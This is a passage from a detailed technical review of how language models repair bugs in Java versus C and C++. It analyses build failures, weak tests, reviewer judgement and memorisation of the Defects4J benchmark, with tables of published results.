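| Returns `NOT_FOUND`, but the project calls the constant `kNotFound` in a header the model did not see | The compiler reports an undeclared identifier | The compiler reports an unknown symbol |
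| Stores `key` in `a[0]` so that the loop always finds a match | The compiler refuses, because `const int *a` makes the array read-only | The code compiles and alters the caller's array, because Java has no read-only arrays |
| Tests `a[i] - key == 0` instead of `a[i] == key`, in a template version of the function | The code compiles for numbers but fails in any file that searches an array of strings | The compiler rejects the generic function immediately, whoever uses it |
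| Changes `int key` to `long key` in the source file but not in the header | Every file compiles, but the linker cannot find the `int` version that other files call | No separate declaration exists, so callers compile against the new version |

Patches can fail to compile in both Java and C++. The main difference is that a C++ patch can cause a compilation error in a file it did not change.

A program that compiles can still crash. Reading outside an array normally fails only one test in Java, but in C++ it can crash the whole test program and prevent the remaining tests from running.

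### How often patches fail before the tests

The most detailed figures for C++ come from LLVM, a compiler project with roughly 50 million lines of code. *LLVM-Bench* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 423 LLVM issues, three quarters of them bugs, and tested four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, first with code retrieved from the repository and then as agents. The table gives average shares of patches.

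| Method | Applied | Built | Resolved the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with retrieved code | 33.1% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Agent | 37.0% | 22.4% | 6.2% |

Almost two thirds of the patches could not be applied. Of those that could, 44% built in the first setting and 60% in the second. The paper's text gives a much lower build rate, 17.88%, for incorrect patches that applied, but that number matches the paper's tables only as a share of all incorrect patches, including those that did not apply.

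In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) asked a Gemini Flash model to fix 64 Java security vulnerabilities. The model returned complete code, so no patch could fail because of a malformed diff. Of its 319 patches, 42 (13.2%) did not compile. Compiling was a poor guide to success, since 95% of the patches for input-validation flaws compiled but none fixed the flaw.

Gemini 3 Flash's patches failed to build more often on LLVM than on Java. In its best setting with retrieved code, 34% of the patches that applied did not build. But LLVM is a very large project and its issues often need changes in several files, so the difference cannot be attributed to the language. The models may also differ, because Al-Maamari's paper identifies the Java model as Gemini 2.0 Flash in one place and 3.0 in another. None of the studies cited here reports compilation rates for the same model on matched Java and C++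 bugs.

C++ patches compile far more often when the program is small. Liu and colleagues counted how many patches compiled for the 640 AtCoder contest bugs, with the faulty lines marked. The shares below exclude duplicate patches.

| Model | ChatRepair | CodeCorrector |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 25% |

The two stronger models seldom wrote invalid C++ when they could see the whole program, so most of the build failures in LLVM are probably related to the project surrounding the patch. Older models show the same pattern in Java. *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested repair by translating faulty code into another language and back. On average, a larger share of the resulting patches compiled for short Java exercises than for Defects4J.

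### What compiler feedback changes

A compiler's error message can help a model correct its patch. The software behind Defects4C classifies each failure as a compile, build, link or test error, locates the error and shortens the message to fit the model's prompt. In the conversational experiment, Wang and colleagues added such feedback to the next turn's prompt.

How much this helps depends on what the message contains. For the patch that changed `int key` to `long key`, the linker error would include the missing function's name and parameter types, `last_index(int const*, int, int)`, which is the declaration the model needed. For `NOT_FOUND`, the compiler might report only that the name does not exist, and the model would have to guess again unless it could search the headers.

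The Defects4C results do not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra tries. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 27 successful repairs of ordinary bugs took 2.4 tries on average, so some came after a failure, but a second try might have worked without any error message. The models also scored lower in conversation than in a single round with ten tries. The paper does not break its results down by the four classes of error.

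The AtCoder experiment suggests that feedback may have diminishing returns. ChatRepair's conversations lasted up to three rounds, so the fourth try presumably started a new conversation. With the faulty lines marked, DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 194 bugs on the first try, 30 more on the second, 8 on the third and 19 on the fourth. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B also gained more on the fourth try than on the third, but GPT-5, which was tested on a harder subset, did not. Weaker models may sometimes benefit more from a new conversation than from another error message, although most of the feedback in this experiment probably concerned failed tests rather than compilation.

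Some build errors are much harder to fix than others. *PhantomRun* (2026) gave models up to five rounds to repair failed builds of open-source software for embedded devices. CodeLlama fixed 65% of the failures in setting up the build environment but an average of 31% of those involving hardware dependencies, the most common type.

Another approach prevents errors while the model is writing. *Copiloting the Copilots* (2023) introduced Repilot, which pairs a model with a completion engine, the part of a code editor that lists the names valid at the cursor. The engine rules out impossible continuations and can fill in rare names itself. On the older set of Java bugs in Defects4J, nearly 60% of Repilot's patches compiled when it generated 1,000, compared with barely 30% for the previous approach. A C++ version would have to process the project's headers and macros with the right build settings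 to determine which names were valid.

Build results can also be used to filter patches. Tian and colleagues pooled the patches from 12 combinations of agent and model, discarded any that did not build, removed duplicates and had a language model choose among the rest. This resolved 22.0% of the LLVM issues, twice as many as the best single combination (10.9%). At least one patch built for 87.5% of the issues, but only 36.2% had a patch that resolved the issue, which leaves about half with code that built but no correct fix. A single patch most often fails because it does not apply or build, but when there are a dozen to choose from, incorrect behavior is the larger problem.

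### Failures of the testing software

Some of these failures have little to do with the model's ability to repair code. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.1 on 350 issues in eight languages, using the general-purpose agent program OpenClaw. They connected OpenClaw to the benchmark with two different adapters. The minimal adapter required the model to write its patch as diff text. With the full adapter, the model edited the project's files and the software exported the changes from Git.

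| Adapter | Patches that could not be applied | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 69.1% | 19.3% |
| Full | under 1.5% | 71.2% |

The failures came from wrong line numbers, miscopied context, bad hunk headers and missing final line breaks. Among the patches that applied, the success rates were much closer, at about 62% with the minimal adapter and 72% with the full one. These patches may have been for easier issues, but most of the 52-point gap clearly came from the format. Someone who saw only the 19.3% could easily have concluded that the model did not generalise beyond the languages it knew best.

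That result makes the LLVM figures harder to interpret. SWE-agent, running Gemini 3 Flash, resolves 78% of the Python issues in SWE-bench Verified but only 4.3% of those in LLVM-Bench, where just 31% of its patches could be applied. Tian and colleagues take failures to apply or build as a sign that models struggle with the project's structure and dependencies, but an agent that edits files directly should rarely produce a patch that Git cannot apply. Some runs may have reached their 50-turn limit without submitting a patch, which ByteDance Seed's *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) describes as a frequent problem for agents with the same limit. The LLVM study has no separate category for missing patches, so its figures cannot show how often this happened.

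Testing software can also put one language at a disadvantage. Agents working on C and C++ projects often compile the code as they go, which leaves binary files behind. If the software exports everything that changed, the patch includes these files and Git may fail to apply it. Multi-SWE-bench had to remove them with a fixed filter. Java creates compiled files too, but its build tools usually put them in a folder that Git ignores. Without the filter, C and C++ scores could have been lower for a reason unrelated to repair. Java caused other problems, such as mixed-up output from tests running in parallel.

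Hidden tests can make a correct patch fail to compile. In some Multi-SWE-bench projects, the new tests use a function or variable that the developer's fix introduces, so they do not compile without it. An agent that fixes the fault but chooses another name fails every test in the file. This may be common in the C++ part of the benchmark. In the three libraries that supply 116 of the 129 C++ issues, almost no tests went from failing to passing after the developer's fix. Instead, an average of 9 to 43 tests per issue went from producing no result to passing, which is consistent with a test program that did not compile before the fix.

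Whether code builds also depends on the machine. *ComBench* (2026) gathered compilation errors from the build logs of four large C and C++ projects and reproduced 200 of 262 distinct errors, but only 12 of the 42 from Bitcoin. A benchmark with the wrong compiler or library version might reject a good patch. Al-Maamari and Tian et al. both guarded against this by confirming that the developers' own fixes built and passed the tests. That check does not catch problems that arise only with a model's output, such as malformed diffs, leftover binaries and unfinished answers.

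On Defects4C, about 19% of CodeLlama-Instruct-34B's answers hit the length limit before the patch was complete. Wang and colleagues offer this as one reason why larger models did not always score higher, but it cannot be the whole reason. If the unfinished answers had succeeded as often as the others, the model's pass@1 at a temperature of 0.8 would have risen from 3.2% to about 4.0%, still below the 7-billion-parameter version's 4.8%.

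Length limits may have hurt Grok Code Fast 1 more in the LLVM study. When its prompt contained up to 50,000 tokens from the files that needed changing, its answers averaged about 7,000 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192. Only 20 of its 423 patches built, but 17 of those resolved their issue. In the same setting, Gemini 3 Flash's answers averaged 410 tokens, and 149 of its patches built and 15 of those resolved their issue. Grok's low build rate may therefore be due more to unfinished answers than to poor C++ ability.

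Patches that fail to apply or build probably explain little of the drop in correct repairs from Defects4J to BugsC++, even though 20% of DeepSeek-Coder's patches in one C++ example did not compile. A patch that passes the tests must have applied, compiled and linked. Across the four models that Sun and colleagues tested, the average share of bugs with at least one passing patch fell from 24.9% on Defects4J to 20.5% on BugsC++, while the share repaired correctly fell much more, from 15.1% to 3.5%. Build failures could still have played a larger part if weaker tests in BugsC++ let through enough extra wrong patches to offset them.

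## Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Most of the drop from Defects4J to BugsC++ appears only after the patches have passed the tests. On Defects4J, DeepSeek-Coder produced a plausible patch for 133 of the 483 bugs (27.5%) and a correct one for 94, so its precision was 70.7%. On BugsC++ it produced plausible patches for nearly the same share of bugs, 27 of 106 (25.5%). But only six of those 27 bugs received a correct patch, a precision of 22.2%. Since the repair rate is the plausible rate times precision, the drop splits into the same two factors:

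$$\frac{25.5\%}{27.5\%} \times \frac{22.2\%}{70.7\%} \approx 0.93 \times 0.31 \approx 0.29$$

DeepSeek-Coder's repair rate on BugsC++ was therefore 0.29 times its rate on Defects4J, almost entirely because its precision was lower. The table shows the same calculation for all four models, using the counts that Sun and colleagues published. The value before each arrow is for Defects4J, and the value after it is for BugsC++.

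| Model | Plausible rate | Factor | Precision | Factor | Repair rate factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 25.5% → 18.9% | 0.74 | 60.2% → 25.0% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 19.3% → 16.0% | 0.83 | 39.8% → 5.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| StarCoder | 27.5% → 21.7% | 0.79 | 64.7% → 13.0% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 27.5% → 25.5% | 0.93 | 70.7% → 22.2% | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Every model lost more than half of its precision. For each model, the 95% Wilson intervals for precision on the two benchmarks do not overlap, but any single model's drop in plausible rate could be due to chance. LLaMA's precision also varied within Java, from 30.2% on Defects4J 1.2 to 60.0% on 2.0, while the three code models stayed between 59% and 71%.

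### What the split says about earlier failures

Compilation errors cannot directly explain the loss of precision, because a patch that passes the tests has already compiled. Most failures to find the faulty line cannot explain it either, because an edit in the wrong place seldom makes a failing test pass. One exception is a patch that adds a check where the program crashes instead of correcting the bad value that causes the crash.

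The plausible rate stayed nearly constant because two changes almost cancelled out. DeepSeek-Coder correctly repaired 19.5% of the Java bugs but 5.7% of the C and C++ bugs, while the share of bugs for which its only passing patches were wrong rose from 8.1% to 19.8%. Among the bugs it did not repair correctly, a wrong patch passed the tests for 39 of 389 in Java (10%) and 21 of 100 in C and C++ (21%).

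If wrong patches had passed for only 10% of the unrepaired bugs in C and C++, as in Java, DeepSeek-Coder's plausible rate on BugsC++ would have been about 15% and its precision about 37%. The drop would then have split almost evenly between the plausible rate (a factor of 0.55) and precision (0.53). Compilation and localisation failures could therefore have prevented many correct repairs without lowering the plausible rate much, because additional wrong patches passed the tests. The other models show the same pattern less strongly. For CodeLlama, wrong patches passed for 12% of the unrepaired bugs in Java and 15% in C and C++.

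In LLVM, most patches failed to apply or build, so test results mattered for few of them. Of the incorrect patches that Tian and colleagues collected, only 0.53% built and changed the right code but then failed a test.

### Weak tests, partial fixes or mistaken reviewers

Weaker tests in BugsC++ could let more wrong patches through. The bugs could also be harder in a way that allows more partial fixes, which handle the tested case but miss others. Or the reviewers, unfamiliar with the C++ code, may have rejected patches equivalent to the developer's fix. Extra tests on the rejected patches would give a different result under each explanation.

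| Explanation | Rejected patches under extra tests | Another prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker tests | Many break behaviour that the original tests ignore | Precision is lowest for bugs with few or narrow tests |
| More partial fixes | Many fail on other cases of the same bug | Precision is lowest for bugs whose fixes cover several cases or places |
| Mistaken reviewers | Many behave exactly like the developer's fix | Reviewers who know the project overturn many verdicts |

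Weaker tests could explain why the rate of plausible patches stayed high, but they cannot by themselves explain the drop in correct repairs. Sun and colleagues inspected all the plausible patches for each bug, so a weaker test suite would have added wrong patches without removing any correct ones.

A tool that stops at the first passing patch can miss a correct patch because it finds a wrong one first. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of two older tools, SPR and Prophet, for which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the tools accepted an early passing patch, searching a larger set of edits led to fewer correct repairs. The conversational experiment on Defects4C also stopped at the first passing patch.

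### How much the tests check

For each bug, *Defects4J* has roughly two tests that fail because of the fault. *Back to the Future!* (2023) counts 1,655 such tests in version 2.0, excluding the Chart project. Sun and colleagues used the test suites supplied with each benchmark, but they do not report how many tests each BugsC++ bug has or how much of the program those tests check.

The number of tests is only a rough guide to their strength. Wu and colleagues note that a test can execute a changed line without checking whether its result is right. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a more direct measure, developed for the Python benchmark SWE-bench. The method makes small edits to the developer's fix that change its behaviour, then keeps the edited versions that still pass every test. Each of these versions reveals a gap in the tests, and a language model uses it to write a new test.

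In the developer's fix for the `last_index` function introduced earlier, for example, the loop moves back one position at a time with `i--`. Changing that to `i -= 2` makes the function skip every second element, yet all four tests still pass. If researchers made similar edits to the fixes in Defects4J and BugsC++, the share of edited fixes that still passed would show which benchmark has weaker tests.

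For Defects4C, Wang and colleagues kept only the tests that the developer's fix turned from failing to passing, but the tests they discarded can catch a patch that breaks something else. For `last_index`, only the search for 7 in {7, 3, 5} would remain, so a patch that replaced the whole function body with `return 0;` would pass.

Defects4C scores count every patch that passes the tests, so they are closer to plausible rates than to repair rates. On BugsC++, 25% of CodeLlama-7B's passing patches were correct. If the same share held for CodeLlama-Instruct-7B on Defects4C, about seven of its 27 conversational repairs of ordinary bugs would be correct. That estimate could easily be too low, because most Defects4C prompts showed the exact code to replace, which leaves less room for a wrong edit.

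More tests can also help a model find a repair. Wang and colleagues observed that the vulnerabilities models repaired often had several tests, and they credit those tests with giving the models richer feedback. So in a conversational experiment, a larger test suite can raise the number of passing patches even though it is harder to satisfy.

Some C and C++ security benchmarks have no ordinary tests. *ExploreRepair* (2026) evaluates a repair system on 169 vulnerabilities in Python, JavaScript and Go, and on 35 in C and C++. For the first group, it reports how many patches stopped the attack but failed the project's unit tests. It could not do so for C and C++ because that benchmark supplies only the attacks. The paper also excluded five of the C and C++ benchmark's original 40 vulnerabilities because the attack test already passed on the faulty version.

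### Questionable entries in BugsC++

Wang and colleagues questioned 68 of the 209 entries in BugsC++ (32.5%). They doubt that every entry is a real bug, but they questioned most of the 68 for other reasons.

| Problem | Entries |
|---|---|
| The faulty hunk is at least 100 lines long | 23 |
| The entry has no runnable tests or lacks the faulty source file | 18 |
| The commit message is missing, or there are several | 16 |
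| The fix spans several files | 7 |
| The change adds a feature | 3 |
| The entry is empty | 1 |

Only the three feature additions are clearly not bugs. A long hunk makes a bug hard to repair but does not make it invalid, and a missing commit message is weak evidence about the code. The seven fixes that span several files should not be among the 106 single-function bugs that Sun and colleagues used.

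The 18 entries with missing tests or source files could matter more for precision. If the testing software treats a missing test as a pass, any patch that compiles would count as plausible. Feature additions could also lower precision, because a model that is given only the old function may produce a patch that passes the new test but doesn't do everything the developer intended.

Even so, bad entries probably explain only a small part of the drop. If a third of the 106 bugs were invalid and DeepSeek-Coder repaired none of those, its repair rate on the rest would be about 8% instead of 5.7%, still less than half its 19.5% on Defects4J.

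### Partial fixes

Chong and colleagues call a patch a partial fix when the bug needs changes at several locations in a function and the model makes only some of them. They traced the generated code by hand with inputs that triggered each bug, and found that a high rate of passing tests did not guarantee correct code. One of their eight projects, the file server Vsftpd, had no test suite.

A fix can also be incomplete when all its edits are in one place. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classifies the mistakes in generated patches, including patches that pass all the developers' tests. In one partial repair, the model corrected the handling of null values on only one of the two code paths that the developer fixed. Other patches add unnecessary conditions, set a boundary wrongly or handle only the specific values in the tests.

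Some wrong patches instead overcorrect the bug. In another of the paper's examples, the developer widened a condition so that a block of code would run in one more situation. The model removed the condition, so the block would always run. Both versions would pass a test of the new situation, and only a test in which the block should not run would distinguish them.

Such mistakes may well be more likely in the faulty functions in BugsC++. Long functions tend to have more paths, and a fix in C or C++ may have to free memory or restore a setting on each of them. But Sun and colleagues do not classify the patches they rejected, so it is unclear how many were partial fixes.

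### The reviewers' judgement

Repair researchers usually review patches themselves. *DynaFix* (2025) describes a common procedure: two authors independently compare each plausible patch with the developer's fix, then discuss disagreements until they agree. Sun and colleagues also had two authors review patches, but do not report how often the two agreed.

Experienced reviewers can disagree. Wang and colleagues' annotators often disagreed at first about whether a commit fixed a real bug. Judging whether two patches are equivalent is a different task, but it also requires understanding code from an unfamiliar project.

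Equivalent patches can look different. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches used different code from the developer's fix, and some changed a different location. In one Defects4C bug, the developer replaced `exponent` with `exponent - minus`, and GPT-3.5 wrote `exponent - 1`. The two are equivalent because the function sets `minus` to 1 at the start and never changes it. A reviewer who looked only at the changed line could easily reject the model's version.

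But reviewers would have to make many such mistakes to explain the whole loss of precision. To match its Java precision on BugsC++, DeepSeek-Coder would need correct patches for 19 of the 27 bugs it plausibly patched. The reviewers would have had to wrongly reject every correct patch for 13 of the 21 bugs they counted as failures. They also accepted C code in the student assignments, where precision was above 90% for all four models, but those programs were tiny and much easier to judge than a function from OpenSSL.

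### Extra checks on C and C++ patches

Tests of newer models confirm that a weak check can accept many wrong C and C++ patches. Meta (2025) introduced AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of vulnerabilities found by fuzzing, which runs a program on many partly random inputs to make it crash. Several models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, tried to repair 113 vulnerabilities that each originated in a single function. The repair program accepted a patch if the code built and the input that had originally caused the crash no longer did so.

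About 60% of the vulnerabilities received such a patch. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes. It also ran the patched program and the developer's version on the same inputs and checked whether their variables and return values matched after the patched function finished. Only 5% to 11% of the vulnerabilities had a patch that passed both checks. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 61.1% to 5.3%.

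Security experts reviewed 44 of Llama 4 Maverick's patches that had survived the fuzzing and accepted five. Those five had also passed the comparison with the developer's version, as had seven wrong patches, while the other 32 had failed it. The comparison was therefore useful for filtering out wrong patches, but it could not replace review.

Meta's initial check was much weaker than a normal test suite because it used one input and did not test whether the rest of the program still worked. The results do not show how weak the tests in BugsC++ are, but they show that a model can have a high plausible rate and very low precision in C and C++, even when its patches compile and stop the original crash.

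Regression tests, which check that existing features still work, also miss some wrong patches. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, whose interpreter is written in C. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the function mistook its two inputs for strings. The developers corrected the check that distinguishes the types. The wrong patch instead raises an error unless both inputs are strings.

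Both patches stop the crash and pass the regression tests that existed before the fix. But the alternative also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should convert into a range of numbers. The developers added a test for this case along with their fix, and only their patch passes it.

Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs for which developers had added tests, 25 of them in C and C++ and the rest in Go and Rust. They found that newer models were better at stopping the crash but only slightly better at passing the developers' added tests. Detailed instructions for building and testing a project had a similar effect. In C and C++, they raised the share of patches that stopped the crash by about 20%, but the patches did not match the developers' intentions more often.

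A patch can also block one route to a fault and leave another open. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that replaying the crash, rerunning the developers' tests and fuzzing can all miss this. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that attacks each accepted patch and requires the next patch to stop any attack that succeeded. On 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java, the attacks defeated accepted patches in 41% of runs. The paper's conclusion does not separate the languages, so this figure does not show whether wrong patches are more common in C and C++.

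Stricter checks may reject valid repairs. A generated test might fail any patch that doesn't reproduce the exact wording of the developer's error message. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses a model to find and rewrite tests that depend on such details before adding tests for code the original tests never reach. Comparing a patch with the developer's version carries the same risk. Wu and colleagues report an audit of 877 passing patches for Python issues, in which 260 behaved differently from the developer's fix on some input. Some of those differences were faults, but others may have been acceptable, and deciding which still took a person who understood what the program was supposed to do.

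## How far Java scores reflect familiarity with Defects4J

The Java score may be inflated, because Defects4J has been public since 2014 and the models may have seen its bugs and fixes in training. The C++ score may be what these models usually achieve on real projects, although the comparisons so far use the Java score as the baseline.

A model may have memorised a fix and reproduce the developer's edit without diagnosing the bug. It may also be familiar with a project from training on many versions of its code, but still have to find the fix. Researchers may also have tuned their methods to Defects4J, which could raise scores even for a tool that was never trained on code.

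### Tools tuned to one benchmark

Signs of tuning to Defects4J appeared before language models became dominant in the field. In *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*, Durieux, Madeiral and colleagues (2019) ran 11 tools on 2,141 Java bugs from five benchmarks, which took 314 days of computing time. These tools mutate code, recombine it or solve constraints. They could not have memorised any fixes because they do not learn from a large body of code.

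| Benchmark | Bugs | Bugs with a passing patch from at least one tool | Attempts that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 395 | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 30.0% | 4.3% |
| IntroClassJava | 297 | 20.9% | 1.2% |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 14.9% | 65.0% |
| Bears | 251 | 10.0% | 52.6% |

All 11 tools did significantly better on Defects4J than on the other benchmarks. Together, they patched 3.2 times as large a share of the bugs in Defects4J as in Bugs.jar, which also comes from large Java projects. Similarly, DeepSeek-Coder's repair rate on Defects4J was 3.4 times its rate on BugsC++, although the older result for the 11 tools counts every patch that passed the tests.

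Durieux and colleagues thought the most likely reason the tools did worse on other benchmarks was that developers had debugged them on Defects4J, so they failed with errors on other projects. The error rates support this, but errors don't explain the whole gap. The tool ARJA patched 86 of the 395 bugs in Defects4J and 21 of the 1,158 in Bugs.jar. Among attempts that did not end in an error, its success rate was still about 22% on Defects4J and 4% on Bugs.jar. Some of those attempts may have reached the two-hour limit.

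They also suggested that Defects4J might contain more of the kinds of bugs these tools can repair, or that its maintainers had made some bugs easier to repair by removing unrelated changes from the fixes. For instance, the faulty version of Closure-51 in Defects4J already contains `isNegativeZero`, a helper method that the developers had added as part of their fix.

Tuning software to a benchmark probably matters less in the BugsC++ comparison, where the models had no extra training for either benchmark. But the way the Defects4J maintainers cleaned the Java bugs could help a language model as much as it helps an older tool.

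### Signs that models remember the code

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, looked for the benchmarks' projects in The Stack, the public code collection behind StarCoder's training data. In its first version they found 80% of the Defects4J repositories and 61% of those in BugsC++. A repository's presence does not show that a model remembers a particular fix, so they also measured how predictable nine models found the fixed files. Their main measure was negative log-likelihood (NLL):

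$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of the file's $N$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gives that token based on the ones before it. A lower NLL means more predictable text. An NLL of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% per token, and an NLL of 0.85 to 43%. The researchers also measured how often a model reproduced the next five tokens exactly. The table shows these rates in brackets.

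| Model | Defects4J | BugsC++ | Java projects from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B-multi | 0.15 (82%) | 0.48 (60%) | 0.85 (48%) |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.44 (64%) | 0.42 (62%) | 0.77 (53%) |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.58 (51%) | 0.56 (51%) | 0.85 (47%) |

CodeGen, a model from 2022, had memorised parts of Defects4J. Given the start of the fixed version of one function from the Commons Lang library, it reproduced the next dozen lines exactly, including the comments.

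The results for CodeLlama-7B are more relevant to the gap between Java and C++, because Sun and colleagues tested the same model. BugsC++ was as predictable to the model as Defects4J, but it repaired only 4.7% of the bugs in BugsC++, compared with 15.3% in Defects4J. Ramos and colleagues write that Defects4J has the lowest NLL for every model, but in their results BugsC++ has a slightly lower NLL for CodeLlama, StarCoder 2 and Mistral. So general familiarity with the files does not seem to explain CodeLlama's lower repair rate on BugsC++.

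However, that comparison lacks a C++ baseline, because the researchers collected recent Java and Python projects but no recent C++ ones. C++ files might be more predictable for reasons unrelated to training, such as long licence notices or repetitive declarations. A whole file's NLL is also weak evidence about the few lines that a fix changes.

In *Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, Kong, Cheng and Xie (2025) wrote prompts that push a model to recall its training data, then compared the models' patches with the developers' fixes. For more than 78% of the bugs the models fixed, the patch was identical to the developer's. But a match may not show memorization, because many small bugs have one obvious fix. A programmer who had never seen `last_index` would probably also change `>` to `>=`.

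Memorisation is easier to recognise when a fix does not follow from the model's own diagnosis. *Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair*, a master's thesis at Delft (de Koning, 2025), describes such a case in the Defects4J bug Lang-43. The faulty function handles a quotation mark and returns without moving past it, so the program reads the same mark repeatedly until it runs out of memory. The developers fixed the bug by adding one line, `next(pos);`.

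Claude 3.7 Sonnet attributed the bug to the wrong part of the function in all ten attempts, yet seven attempts passed the tests. In six, it also added the missing line or an equivalent without explaining why. When de Koning rewrote the function without changing its behaviour, the model made the same wrong diagnosis and no attempt passed. Recall of the fix is the simplest explanation for this pattern, although models do not always explain their edits accurately.

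### Rewriting the bugs in Defects4J

If a model depends on remembering a function's text, changing that text should lower its score even when the bug stays the same. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair*, used this idea to create Defects4J-Trans. They applied five kinds of rewrite to each single-function bug wherever the code allowed:

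- replacing variable names with new ones that a small language model suggested
- turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and the reverse
- replacing `switch` statements with a series of `if` statements
- adding up to three pieces of code that can never run
- negating the conditions of `if` statements twice.

A Java version of `last_index` might come out like this:

```java
static int lastIndex(int[] values, int count, int target) {
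    int pos = count - 1;
    while (pos > 0) {
        if (false) { count = 0; }
        if (!(!(values[pos] == target))) return pos;
        pos--;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The loop still stops before position 0, and changing `>` to `>=` still fixes it. Li and colleagues checked by hand and with the projects' tests that the rewritten functions behaved like the originals.

They then gave 11 models with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters 200 tries at each bug, using the same kind of two-example prompt as the BugsC++ comparison. The table shows the average and five of the models.

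| Model | Bugs with a correct patch | Fall | Bugs with a plausible patch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarChat2-15B | 92 → 30 | 67.4% | 152 → 55 | 63.8% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-33B | 87 → 37 | 57.5% | 119 → 61 | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 94 → 45 | 52.1% | 133 → 76 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 63 → 36 | 42.9% | 114 → 73 | 36.0% |
| Speechless-CodeLlama-34B | 107 → 66 | 38.3% | 160 → 108 | 32.5% |
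| Average of all 11 | 78.3 → 39.5 | 49.48% | 124.2 → 70.9 | 42.90% |

Every model lost more than a third of its correct repairs. For both models tested in two sizes, the larger version lost a greater share. Li and colleagues attribute this to larger models having overfitted the original benchmark more.

DeepSeek-Coder-33B's counts on the original bugs, 94 correct and 133 plausible, match those that Sun and colleagues published, so the two papers probably report the same run, and their drops can be compared from the same starting point. After the rewriting, the model's plausible rate fell to 0.57 times its original value and its precision to 0.84 times. On BugsC++, its plausible rate was 0.93 times the original value and its precision 0.31 times.

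Rewriting therefore mainly stopped the model from finding patches that passed the tests. On BugsC++, the model found such patches almost as often, but most were wrong. If lost familiarity were the main cause of the drop on BugsC++, the two patterns would probably look more alike, although weaker tests in BugsC++ could hide the resemblance.

Stronger systems still repair many of the rewritten bugs. *CausalRepair* (2026) reports that the newer model DeepSeek-V3 correctly repaired 97 of them on its own, 200 with the ReinFix system and 289 with the paper's own method. This many correct repairs are unlikely to depend on recognising the exact text of a function, although the model may still have learned about the projects in training.

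### Does rewriting make the code harder?

A lower repair score after rewriting is evidence of memorisation only if the rewritten code is no harder to repair. The rewritten code in Defects4J-Trans probably is harder. Li and colleagues saw many patches that repeatedly edited the added dead code or the double negations instead of the real fault.

If such misdirected edits caused most of the loss, marking the faulty line should have restored most of the repairs. For four models with some of the largest falls, the average number of correct repairs had dropped from 75 to 32. A comment marking the faulty line raised it to 49, recovering 17 of the 43 lost repairs. The failing test and its error message raised it to 58, and a bug report raised it to 68. Misdirected edits may explain less than half of the loss, unless the models sometimes ignored the comment, as Li and colleagues suspect.

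In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked ten developers to judge whether more than 1,000 automatic rewrites of Defects4J bugs looked natural. The developers considered 58.8% natural and 19.3% unnatural. Only 52.4% of the rewrites that changed a repair tool's result were natural, so a test that mixes natural and unnatural rewrites exaggerates how fragile the tools are on realistic code.

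Rewriting code can halve repair scores even on bugs that models are less likely to have memorised. In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) rewrote small Java programs with hand-inserted bugs and tested five older models that other researchers had trained for repair. Each model had ten tries per bug, with the faulty line marked. Renaming a single local variable lowered scores by 50.5% to 57.3%.

The actual drops appear to be slightly larger, because the published scores seem to count each repaired bug twice in the denominator. For example, the paper gives a score of 12.5%, or one in eight, for a set of only seven bugs. With this corrected, CodeT5-base went from 33 repairs among 100 bugs to 14, and the five models' drops range from 58% to 63%.

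In the same experiment, renaming a parameter had almost no effect, and exchanging `for` and `while` loops reduced the models' repairs by between 5% and 17%. It is unclear why renaming a local variable should matter so much more than renaming a parameter, and Rabbi and Yang do not test an explanation. But if small models can lose half their repairs when one name changes in an unfamiliar program, a similar fall on Defects4J does not prove that they had memorised the fixes.

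More natural rewrites have a much smaller effect on stronger models. In the thesis, de Koning used only changes that developers had rated as natural, such as replacing names with synonyms, swapping the two sides of a comparison and nesting an `else if`. The prompt included the faulty function, its documentation, a failing test and the error. Each model had ten attempts at each version, with up to five patches per attempt. The table shows the share of attempts with at least one passing patch, before and after rewriting.

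| Model | Defects4J (401 bugs) | GitBug-Java (35 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.9% → 63.8% | 63.4% → 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% → 44.4% | 24.6% → 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.8% → 26.7% | 23.7% → 20.3% |

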